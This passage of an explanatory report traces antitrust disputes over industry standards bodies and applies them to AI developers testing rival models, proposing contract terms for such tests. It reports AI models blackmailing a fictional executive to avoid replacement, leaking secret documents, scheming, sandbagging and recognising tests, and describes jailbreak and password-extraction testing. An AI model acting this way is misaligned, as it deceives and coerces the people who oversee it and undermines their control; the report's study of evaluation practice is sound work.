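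M&M's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel learned about the letter several months later from a former customer and complained to ASME, which referred the complaint to the same subcommittee, by then chaired by James. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but its reply also confirmed the intent of the original letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Many customers stayed away from Hydrolevel. After the Wall Street Journal reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. James's role became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee nearly four years after the letter.

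In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was skilled at persuading code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products".

Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability, even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that only ASME could systematically stop its volunteers from misusing that reputation.

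Three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that it might stop answering them if one dishonest reply could cost it millions. ASME instead began publishing its answers, and found some that needed correcting. An AI industry body that lets members' staff write safety findings in its name would have good reason to publish them too.

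### Packing a vote

The steel industry's campaign against plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, ended in a crowded meeting. Almost all conduit was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version that it described as cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was scientific evidence that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

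The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Many insurers and inspectors reject products that fall outside the code. An expert panel of the association approved plastic conduit in December 1979, according to the Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Whichever members attended the 1980 annual meeting would make the final decision.

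According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, supplied 155 of the recruits, including a sales director's wife. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured it by 390 to 164.

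Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. A jury later agreed that Allied had broken no rules, and found that it had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which was tripled to $11.4 million under antitrust law.

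Allied argued that it had only been lobbying. American law lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt a rival, and Allied considered the vote part of that process because so many governments adopted the electrical code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body and people with a financial interest in excluding plastic conduit had cast the deciding votes. The Court added that Allied could have presented accurate scientific evidence to an impartial committee. The Department of Justice and FTC had likewise said in their brief that giving a standards body accurate information about a rival's safety problems would generally be lawful.

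The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. The initial height limit suggests that its members took the danger of fumes in tall buildings seriously. Allied may have had a reasonable safety argument, but it paid people to win a vote instead of trying to persuade the voters. Similarly, an AI developer might sincerely believe that a rival's downloadable model is dangerous and still break the law by filling a standards committee with its own employees and business partners.

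### Agreeing not to build a cleaner car

In two cases, car makers were accused of, or admitted to, harming customers by cooperating with each other rather than by trying to exclude a rival. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on such equipment for free. This could have spread clean technology faster, but the department alleged that they had also agreed not to install or advertise a new device until all of them were ready.

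According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait an extra year before fitting cars outside California with a system that stopped fumes escaping from the engine's crankcase, although some could have fitted it sooner. In 1964 they told California that they couldn't control exhaust fumes until the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a law requiring exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could meet the earlier deadline with their own technology.

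The head of Los Angeles County's air pollution agency had publicly accused the industry of holding back pollution controls, and a federal grand jury later heard evidence. The Justice Department chose to bring a civil case, which ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but the decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents to others for free. Because there was no trial, the complaint's account remains an allegation.

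The European Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions rests on firmer evidence, because Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen admitted taking part. Their engineers met regularly to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills, and exchanged information about how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 this removed the companies' uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required.

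Daimler revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €727 million. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. This was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, as the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission had no objection to the companies agreeing on the shape of the AdBlue filler neck, discussing the liquid's quality or jointly developing dosing software.

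Developers that test each other's models could reach a similar agreement without excluding anybody. Suppose a regulation requires models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and a joint test shows that Firm A and Firm B could each reach 99%. If they agree to stop at 95% to save money, each model will answer 5,000 of every 100,000 dangerous requests instead of 1,000. The firms could lawfully agree on how to count refusals, much as the car makers could agree on a filler neck, but each should decide separately how far to exceed the legal minimum.

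### Certifiers that won in court

A week before the Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body that had taken nearly two years to approve a product. Consolidated Metal Products made sucker rods, the long steel rods that drive pumps at the bottom of oil wells. Manufacturers normally forged each rod from a single piece of steel. Consolidated saved money by screwing separate ends onto a shaft, and in June 1981 it asked API for permission to use API's mark of quality. API did not grant permission until April 1983, and Consolidated sued seven days later.

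The Fifth Circuit's *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) explains why API won without a trial. The API subcommittee that doubted Consolidated's new rod was made up of companies that bought rods, so they had no reason to drive a cheaper supplier out of business. API's written specification set measurable requirements for strength, dimensions and threads. API had also accepted that another unconventional design, with welded ends, could meet the specification, which suggested that it wasn't trying to protect the traditional method.

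Nobody had to buy approved rods, either, and Consolidated sold nearly 12 million feet of rods without the mark in 1981. The judges compared API's approval to a good review in Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests household products. They assumed for the sake of argument that the delay was unjustified, but held that an honest mistake by a certifier does not by itself violate antitrust law. Otherwise, federal courts would have to review the technical decisions of every standards committee, and the fear of triple damages would discourage industries from setting useful standards.

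Competitors had more control over the standard in Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute, which another appeals court decided the same year. Clamp-All made couplings for joining iron pipes. The institute, an association of pipe manufacturers, published a specification for a coupling of a different design, and Clamp-All claimed this was part of a plan to exclude it. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion rejecting the claim. He reasoned that a shared specification can be a cheaper way to inform builders about what they are buying than separate ones from each manufacturer, and can help maintain quality. If Clamp-All lost sales only because its competitors had given customers useful information, antitrust law offered it no remedy.

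### What separated abuse from honest testing

The table compares the five disputes over tests and standards. Radiant Burners' entries are allegations.

| Case | Who controlled the decision | Pressure on buyers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiant Burners | A committee that included competitors and utilities | Utilities refused to supply gas | The case could proceed |
| Hydrolevel | A chairman who had helped a competitor write the question | 46 states had adopted the code | ASME was liable |
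| Allied Tube | A meeting packed by competitors | Many governments, insurers and inspectors relied on the code | Allied was liable |
| Consolidated | API staff, after advice from buyers | None shown | API won |
| Clamp-All | Competing manufacturers | No unlawful pressure shown | The institute won |

Competitors took part in the decision in all three cases where the complaining company succeeded, but also in Clamp-All, where it failed. A competitor's involvement therefore justifies a closer look at a test but does not prove abuse. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends committees that include people with a financial interest, provided the interests are balanced and everyone discloses them. Such people often know the product best. Hydrolevel's opponents did not meet the disclosure condition, because nobody outside their circle knew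 that the person answering the letter had helped to write it.

Abuse did not require secrecy, since competitors abused both ASME's boiler code and the fire association's voting rules, which anyone could read. Clear technical criteria still helped API show that it had an honest reason for hesitating. Such criteria would also have made it easier to check Radiant Burners' claim that approved burners were more dangerous than its own.

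The right to appeal did not determine the outcome of these cases. Indian Head could appeal to the fire association's board, and Allied still lost in court. Consolidated complained that API offered no appeal, but the Fifth Circuit called this irrelevant because antitrust law does not require private organisations to provide due process. Appeals are still useful because they may correct mistakes before anyone sues, but the people who hear them need to be different from those who made the original decision. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to a subcommittee chaired by its competitor's vice-president.

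Whether buyers could ignore the result explains more of the outcomes. Consolidated's customers could buy its rods without a seal, while Radiant Burners' customers allegedly couldn't get gas. When a government adopts a private standard, the people who control the standard gain some of the government's power over the market, so a single letter from ASME could do a lot of damage. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that companies face stricter scrutiny when they enforce a standard together than when they only agree on one.

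In Allied's case, a sincere concern about safety did not excuse abuse, but such a concern can still protect an honest decision. In the Hydrolevel case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation of the code that was reasonably supported by health or safety considerations.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The boiler code stated in one sentence what a fuel cut-off had to do, and an engineer could check whether a device did it. AI developers have no equivalent standard, and they disagree about which prompts to use, how hard to try to make a model fail, how to score the answers and what failure rate is acceptable. This makes a biased AI test harder to recognise than a standards meeting packed with one side's supporters. It also makes an honest tester easier to accuse, because the tester can't show that a rival's product fell short of a specification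 like the American Petroleum Institute's.

Few AI models need an official seal before anyone can buy them. A rival's report that a model gives dangerous answers may drive away some customers, but others can still buy it. For now, most cross-developer evaluations are therefore closer to the advisory approval in Consolidated's case than to the seal that Radiant Burners wanted. This could change if governments or large customers adopted the standards of the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan to launch by early 2027. Whoever controlled those standards might then have the kind of influence that M&M had through ASME.

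Anyone with an account can usually test a public AI model, whereas Hydrolevel couldn't issue its own interpretation of the boiler code and Radiant Burners couldn't award itself a seal. If Firm A publishes a misleading result about Firm B's public model, Firm B, a university or a journalist can run the same prompts. A false claim might then last for days instead of the four years it took to expose James. But outsiders can't repeat the test if Firm A doesn't publish its method, or if it tested an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

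Customers can also judge the quality of a steel rod more easily than the safety of an AI model. The Fifth Circuit expected oil companies to stop trusting API's mark if rods without it worked just as well. A customer who uses a chatbot for years may never learn whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. An unfair safety rating could therefore mislead customers for longer than an unfair rating of a rod, unless someone other than the rater repeats the test.

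## Setting the terms of a test between rivals

Two AI developers can agree on who controls a test, and what each may do with the results, before testing begins. In the disputes over boiler parts and electrical conduit, companies did not contest control of a test until the damage was done. The joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 is the best guide to which terms matter.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

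OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The exchange left out GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interrupted the tests, but left the models' refusal training in place. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes this as special API access.

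OpenAI measured four kinds of behaviour. "Scheming" here includes lying about a task and deliberately underperforming on one.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's method | Results for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions above the user's | One test had simulated attackers try to extract a secret password | Both scored a perfect 1.000 on the password test, as did o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | One test put 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each | Slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini |
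| Avoiding false statements | Questions about people and facts, without web access | Refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more but made more false statements |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

OpenAI's staff read many of the jailbreak answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's lower score. The automatic grader tended to mark tactful refusals as failures, and the Claude models refused tactfully more often. A company that wanted to embarrass its rival could have published the score without checking the answers.

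Anthropic staged scenarios to see whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves. None seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

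The results for o4-mini show why a second company's tests are useful. The model resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks well, but Anthropic found it too willing to help with misuse. Anthropic may only have confirmed a known problem, since OpenAI says the misuse findings broadly matched its existing work.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison. It knew its own models better, and its staff had written many of the prompts while looking for weaknesses in those models, so they could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

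The two companies published their reports on the same day, 27 August. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by then, so customers were reading about models it had already begun to replace. OpenAI does not say in its report whether either company could read or correct the other's draft.

In the dispute described earlier, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the testing. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* calls the joint exercise intriguing for that reason. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. A separate contract and account for the test would let them keep it even during a dispute between the companies' commercial teams.

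### The draft agreement of 2026

The two companies discussed a more formal successor in 2026 but dropped it at the contract stage. The talks took place before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology, according to The Information.

Ehsan suggests that one reason such deals fail is that a company that shows a rival where its own model breaks suffers the commercial harm immediately, while the safety benefit is spread among everyone. That explanation is less convincing here, because the draft covered only models already on sale, which the rival can examine as a customer. Legal liability for ignoring a rival's warning may have mattered more, but neither explanation is confirmed.

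Musk's plan for early access was still a proposal when he repeated it in September. According to 李, he also wanted developers to make their safety-testing tools open source. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Felstead lists joint testing among several useful forms of collaboration but leaves the structure of a formal agreement to further work. The terms below are an attempt at such a structure.

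### Consent, purpose and choice of model

Written consent protects an honest tester from the accusation that the test broke a ban on use by competitors, but it restrains a dishonest tester only if it also states a narrow purpose, because "safety research" could cover almost anything. OpenAI, for example, counted factual accuracy as part of safety, and so it published that Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions about music but only 33% of those about history. That finding would also be useful to a product manager. Any customer could have measured it, but a tester with privileged access could collect similar facts that customers can't.

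The contract should therefore name the dangers under test. A narrow purpose can, however, stop a tester from following up unexpected results. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered unusual areas, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI had not prioritised. A clause that lets the tester request a new topic, and gives the other company two working days to answer, would preserve some of the tester's freedom to explore.

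Consent also means that the developer knows it is being tested. If it knows which account belongs to the rival, it could supply a better-behaved model through that account. To discourage this, the contract can let the tester send some of the same prompts through an ordinary customer account. Customers get the model with its filters on, so that account should produce fewer dangerous answers than the test account. If it produces more, the developer would need to explain why.

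Limiting the test to released models keeps launch plans private but delays any warning until after release. A developer could also evade the limit by "releasing" a model to a few customers, so the contract should define a released model as one that any business can buy.

### Fixing the prompts in advance

A tester that chooses its prompts before it starts can't later add questions to help its product team or quietly drop those on which the rival did well. The rival shouldn't see the prompts, though, because it could train its model to pass.

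Firm A can use a cryptographic hash to commit to its list of prompts before the test without showing the list to Firm B. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long file from its hash. Firm A sends Firm B the hash before the test and gives the list itself to a neutral custodian, such as a law firm with technical staff. If the custodian later computes the same hash from the prompts used in the test, Firm A used the list it promised.

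This proves that the list didn't change, but Firm A could have put commercial questions in it from the start. The custodian should therefore read a random sample. If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are disguised product research, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing them all. If only 100 are disguised, that chance rises to about 61% (0.99^50). A sample will catch large-scale abuse but not a few well-chosen questions, and it works only if the reader can recognise a commercial question.

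Fixed prompts also make a weaker safety test. In one of OpenAI's tests, staff had found successful conversations by probing particular models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word, whereas a determined attacker would have adapted to Claude's replies. A reasonable compromise is to fix most of the prompts and allow a few improvised ones, each with a written reason.

The open-source testing tools Musk suggested would let everyone inspect the questions, but developers could then tune their models to do well on them. Companies could publish the tools and keep the prompts private.

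### Clean teams and meetings

A clean team is a small group that may see a rival's information but may not pass it to product staff. The idea comes from mergers. A buyer needs to study the other company's prices and customers to value the company, but the two will still be competitors if the deal collapses. So they give the details to outside lawyers, consultants and employees with no role in sales or strategy. A lawyer checks what the team reports, and managers see totals and averages.

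Courts and regulators consider how companies protect the information they share. In Omnicare v. UnitedHealth (2011), a US appeals court rejected a claim that two insurers had colluded before they merged, partly because they had been careful about how they shared pricing information. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal before it was allowed to. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. European courts later reduced the fine slightly.

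Clean teams are harder to staff in AI. An accountant can value a company without setting its prices, but the people best at making a model misbehave often help to train models. Excluding them weakens the test, and a small developer may have nobody else. One solution is for these people to design the prompts and for the clean team to run the prompts and read the answers.

Averages are also less useful in a safety test than in a merger. Knowing that a model gave dangerous answers to 3% of prompts won't help its developer fix it. The developer should get the full details, while the tester's managers need only the summary.

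A member of the clean team could get around these rules with a hint. If she suggests that the product team compare how the two models handle long spreadsheets, her colleagues can do so as ordinary customers, and nothing will show where the idea came from. The company can reduce this risk, but not remove it completely, by keeping the clean team small, recording who joins it and keeping its members off competing products for some time afterwards.

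Companies also need rules for conversations between the two teams. Trade associations usually circulate an agenda that a lawyer has checked, keep minutes and forbid members to discuss prices, costs, customers or future plans. A lawyer often attends, and anyone who hears a forbidden subject raised is supposed to object, leave and have the objection recorded. In July 2026 Musk suggested that leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Such calls would need all these precautions, because people who talk regularly become less careful. The precautions slow down discussion of urgent flaws, and they don't cover private messages between engineers who used to work together.

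The Frontier Model Forum has published part of such a system. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that in March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

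Only members may receive the information. The Forum says it worked with members' lawyers to limit the scope and establish legal protections, but the announcement doesn't describe those protections or list forbidden subjects. Felstead also found very few public details about how the sharing works. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* addresses a separate issue, the handling of personal data.

Capabilities of concern is the category that most needs further rules. A warning that models can now find a certain type of software flaw helps every company prepare, but if it identifies one member's next model, it also gives competitors information about that member's product plans. Two companies that borrow the Forum's categories should therefore add a rule that reports may describe a danger but may not reveal an unreleased model or its launch date.

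### What happens to the answers

A data-use limit is a binding restriction on how anyone may use the prompts, answers and findings of a test, meant mainly to prevent distillation. A ban on "training on outputs" would be too narrow, because a company could paraphrase the answers, train on the grades or use the rival's model to grade its own model's work. The limit should cover anything that staff or software derive from the answers. It should also bind the company under test, which could otherwise train its model on the tester's prompts.

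A data-use limit that bans all learning would harm safety. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wrote that studying how both companies approached false statements had been valuable. In the earlier example, Firm B's model refused 400 dangerous prompts that Firm A's model answered. The contract could let Firm A rewrite its rules and write its own refusals but forbid it to copy Firm B's. A bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would put a data-use limit into law, but two companies can agree on one without legislation.

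The terms need to cover retention as well as use, because a company can obey a data-use limit for months and then forget why it has the files. Early deletion prevents an engineer from finding old answers and adding them to a training set, but it also prevents anyone from checking the grading. If OpenAI had deleted Claude's answers as soon as the automatic grader marked them, it could not have discovered the grader's mistakes. The promise in the 2026 draft not to keep the other company's data, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, might have caused this problem if the companies had read it strictly.

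A fixed deletion date after publication would leave time for checking. The contract also needs an exception for lawsuits. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must keep relevant evidence, and the defendants in Buist v. Anthropic may already have to keep messages about joint safety work. A company that deleted such messages on schedule could face penalties in court and would look as if it were hiding evidence.

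Deleting data doesn't undo training already done on it. The contract should therefore require a company that trains a model on forbidden data to withdraw that model or retrain it from an earlier version. The expense would deter most companies, but only if somebody can detect the breach.

Detection depends partly on logs kept by the company under test. They show how many answers the tester received, when it received them and whether anyone used the account for something else. However, full logs would contain the tester's prompts. Firm B could keep only the time, size and model version of each request and send an encrypted copy of the contents to the custodian, who would open it only in a dispute. This adds expense and another place where the data could leak.

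Logs of this kind would only partly support Musk's claim that a rival could not distil a model unnoticed. They record what left Firm B's computers but not what Firm A did with it, so Firm A also needs to log who opened the answers and where they copied them. Someone could still photograph a screen, but building a training set by photographing thousands of answers would be slow.

### Reciprocity and publication

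If two companies test each other, neither sees its rival's product without showing its own, and each has a reason to treat the other's data with care. In the 2025 tests, both companies tested each other and published their results. Reciprocity can also make the tests too gentle, since a company that expects to be tested in turn may not want to try very hard. The contract can set a minimum number of prompts and hours, but effort is difficult to enforce.

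Strict reciprocity would also exclude anyone without a leading model to offer in return. A university has no model to exchange, and a small developer may not have enough staff to test a larger developer's model. Two large companies should therefore avoid promising to test only each other, because that promise would add a restriction on competitors to an otherwise useful project.

The company under test has legitimate reasons to read a draft, such as correcting mistakes, removing instructions that would help criminals and protecting trade secrets. But it may label an embarrassing result confidential or delay the report until the model is out of date. Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what independent evaluators published, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators,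 and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

The greater danger may be that both rivals prefer silence. They could agree to overlook each other's worst results, and customers would learn nothing. They can prevent this by promising to publish by a fixed date, whatever the result. The tested company should have a right to reply but no veto, and a neutral party should settle disputes over confidential passages. Publishing on a fixed date reduces safety somewhat if a flaw has not yet been repaired, so the report can describe that flaw in general terms and give the details later.

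### A model protocol for Firm A and Firm B

Suppose Firm A still wants to send Firm B's model 9,000 prompts that invite dangerous behaviour and 1,000 coding tasks. The two firms could agree on the following terms. The figures are invented, except those from the earlier example, and real companies would need a lawyer to adapt the terms.

1. **Purpose.** Firm A may test whether Firm B's released model helps users make biological weapons or writes code with security holes. The test lasts 20 business days.
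2. **Access.** Firm B provides one API account with its filters switched off. It does not provide a helpful-only model, log-probabilities or any unreleased version. Firm A may also send 200 of the prompts through an ordinary customer account.
3. **Prompts.** Firm A gives Firm B a hash of the 10,000 prompts and gives the list to a custodian, who reads a random 50. Firm A may add 500 improvised prompts, with a reason for each. It may receive no more than 7 million tokens in total.
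4. **People.** Six testers and one lawyer may read the answers. For six months afterwards, none of them may train models or plan products that compete with Firm B's.
5. **Code.** A program checks all 1,000 coding answers for security holes on a closed server. The testers may read only the answers it flags and another 50 chosen at random.
6. **Use.** Neither firm may train a model on the other's prompts or answers, or on anything derived from them. Firm A may write its own refusals to the dangerous prompts after seeing which ones Firm B's model refused.
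7. **Records.** Firm B logs the time and size of each request, and the custodian keeps the encrypted contents for two years. Firm A logs every time someone opens an answer and deletes its copies 90 days after publication, unless the law requires it to keep them.
8. **Warnings.** Firm A reports any serious danger within 24 hours. Firm B has 30 days to fix it before Firm A publishes the details. Neither firm may ask the other about launch dates, prices or customers.
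9. **Publication.** Firm B sees the draft for 15 business days and may correct facts or ask for cuts. The custodian decides disputed cuts within five days. Firm A publishes within 60 days of the end of the test and includes Firm B's reply.
10. **Return test.** Firm B may test Firm A's released model on the same terms within six months. Both firms stay free to improve, price and release their products as they like, and to test or be tested by anyone else.
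11. **Breach.** Firm B may close the account if Firm A breaks these terms. Either firm may ask the custodian to inspect the other's records, and a firm that trains on forbidden data must withdraw the model or retrain it from an earlier version.

The test would come close to the token limit. The planned prompts would produce about 5.6 million tokens, and 500 improvised prompts at 2,000 tokens each would add 1 million. The 200 customer prompts, at 400 tokens each, would add about 80,000, for a total of nearly 6.7 million.

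The rule on code matters more than the token limit, because the coding answers are the most useful for training. If the program flags 80 of them, the testers will read those and the random 50, or about 260,000 tokens instead of 2 million. Firm A still learns how often Firm B's model writes insecure code, and can use the random 50 to estimate how many security holes the program missed.

Some of these terms would slow the test and add perhaps several weeks of negotiation. Two companies testing public models with ordinary accounts could drop the custodian and the closed server. They should keep the rules on training, conversations, publication and the purpose of the test, which take little effort and address the most likely disputes.

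### What staff cannot unlearn

The main objection to all these terms is that testers cannot unlearn what they find. A tester who discovers that Firm B's model fails at a certain kind of task will remember it after deleting every file, and may act on it without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues raised a similar worry about independent evaluators who work for several developers.

The objection applies much more to competitive intelligence than to distillation. A person can remember a weakness, a surprising strength or a clever method, but not thousands of worked answers. Storage rules and data-use limits can therefore protect the answers from Firm B's model, though not every fact about it.

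Many of those facts also lose value quickly. A weakness in GPT-4o was less useful to a competitor once OpenAI had launched GPT-5. This is why the testers are restricted for six months, by which time much of what they learned about one version would probably be out of date. But knowledge of how a company builds its filters or trains its models may stay useful for years, and a six-month restriction would do little to protect it.

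The law offers limited protection when a tester changes jobs. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a US appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from starting work at a competitor for several months, because he would inevitably have relied on PepsiCo's secrets. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, have rejected that reasoning, and the state also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Firm A could keep a tester away from its own product team, but it probably couldn't stop her from joining another developer's, though she would still have a duty not to disclose trade secrets.

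The firms could prevent some of this learning by having the custodian run the prompts and send Firm A only the scores. But Firm A could not then catch the kind of grading mistakes that OpenAI found by reading Claude's answers. A custodian with enough expertise could read the answers instead, but it would then be doing most of the testing itself.

Firm B should therefore assume that Firm A's staff will remember whatever they see. If the model is public, they will mostly see what a diligent customer could discover, and a useful warning may justify the small loss of secrecy. Firm B should not show a competitor, under any protocol, information that would seriously harm Firm B if the competitor remembered it, such as the design of its safeguards or the abilities of its next model.

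## Judging a published safety comparison of rival models

A developer that tests a rival's public model without an agreement decides alone which details to publish, and the rival gets no chance to correct a draft. The comparison can therefore mislead readers even if every number in it is accurate.

### How a truthful comparison can mislead

Suppose Firm A's and Firm B's models are equally safe. Firm A runs 20 different tests on both, and chance alone decides which model does better on each. Firm A's model should win about ten. If Firm A publishes only five of those wins, customers will see its model beat Firm B's on every published test.

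Firm A can also bias the comparison before running any tests, by choosing behaviours that it has trained its own model to avoid. If it keeps rewording its prompts until Firm B's model fails, that model will look worse than one that nobody tried as hard to break. Prompts that Firm A developed by making its own model fail will bias the comparison against Firm A, unless it has since trained its model to pass them.

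Unequal settings are easy to miss. A model may behave better with more time to reason, extra filters, or a system prompt that tells it how to behave. Using Firm A's own model as the grader could also bias the results, because it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Firm A can also publish just before Firm B launches a new model, so that Firm B can't yet respond with the new model's scores.

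### Anthropic's blackmail study

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor during a test. The story attracted wide attention, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to show that rivals' models would do the same. The next month Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers.

Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email. In the main test, Anthropic instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that an executive who disagreed with that goal was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. The prompts never told the model to blackmail him, but they implied that nothing else would work. A second test kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. In a third test, the model's goals conflicted with the company's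 but nobody threatened to replace it, and it could leak secret documents to a competitor. Anthropic ran each test 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
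| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

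Anthropic's newest large model tied for worst in the first test and was the worst in the second, which makes a plan to embarrass competitors seem unlikely. The prompts probably also put Claude at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had repeatedly reworded them to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave. It acknowledged that it had not searched for scenarios in which other developers' models might do worse.

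The table also shows how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, but it leaked documents in 99 of 100 runs. A company could have made OpenAI look good or bad by publishing only one column. Small differences between scores mean little, because with 100 runs a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

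The presentation was more open to criticism than the data. Anthropic's first chart showed only five of the 16 models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more, and the full chart came much further down the page. Fortune (2025) then reported that DeepSeek-R1 had "the lowest rate at 79%", although seven models had scored lower.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models in the comparison, graded the responses together with a program that searched for fixed phrases. Sonnet 3.7's own results were unusually good, so a reader might want a second opinion. But blackmail is fairly easy to recognise in an email, and Anthropic released its code so that others could repeat the experiment. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study on the forum LessWrong, later ran similar scenarios on 22 models from nine developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have largely fixed the problem in their latest models.

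### The political even-handedness comparison

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of political bias, which is closer to product quality than to the dangers most safety tests cover. The comparison had commercial value because AI companies were adjusting to the Trump administration's new rules on what the government would buy, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 was less biased than its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

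Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The grader checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed.

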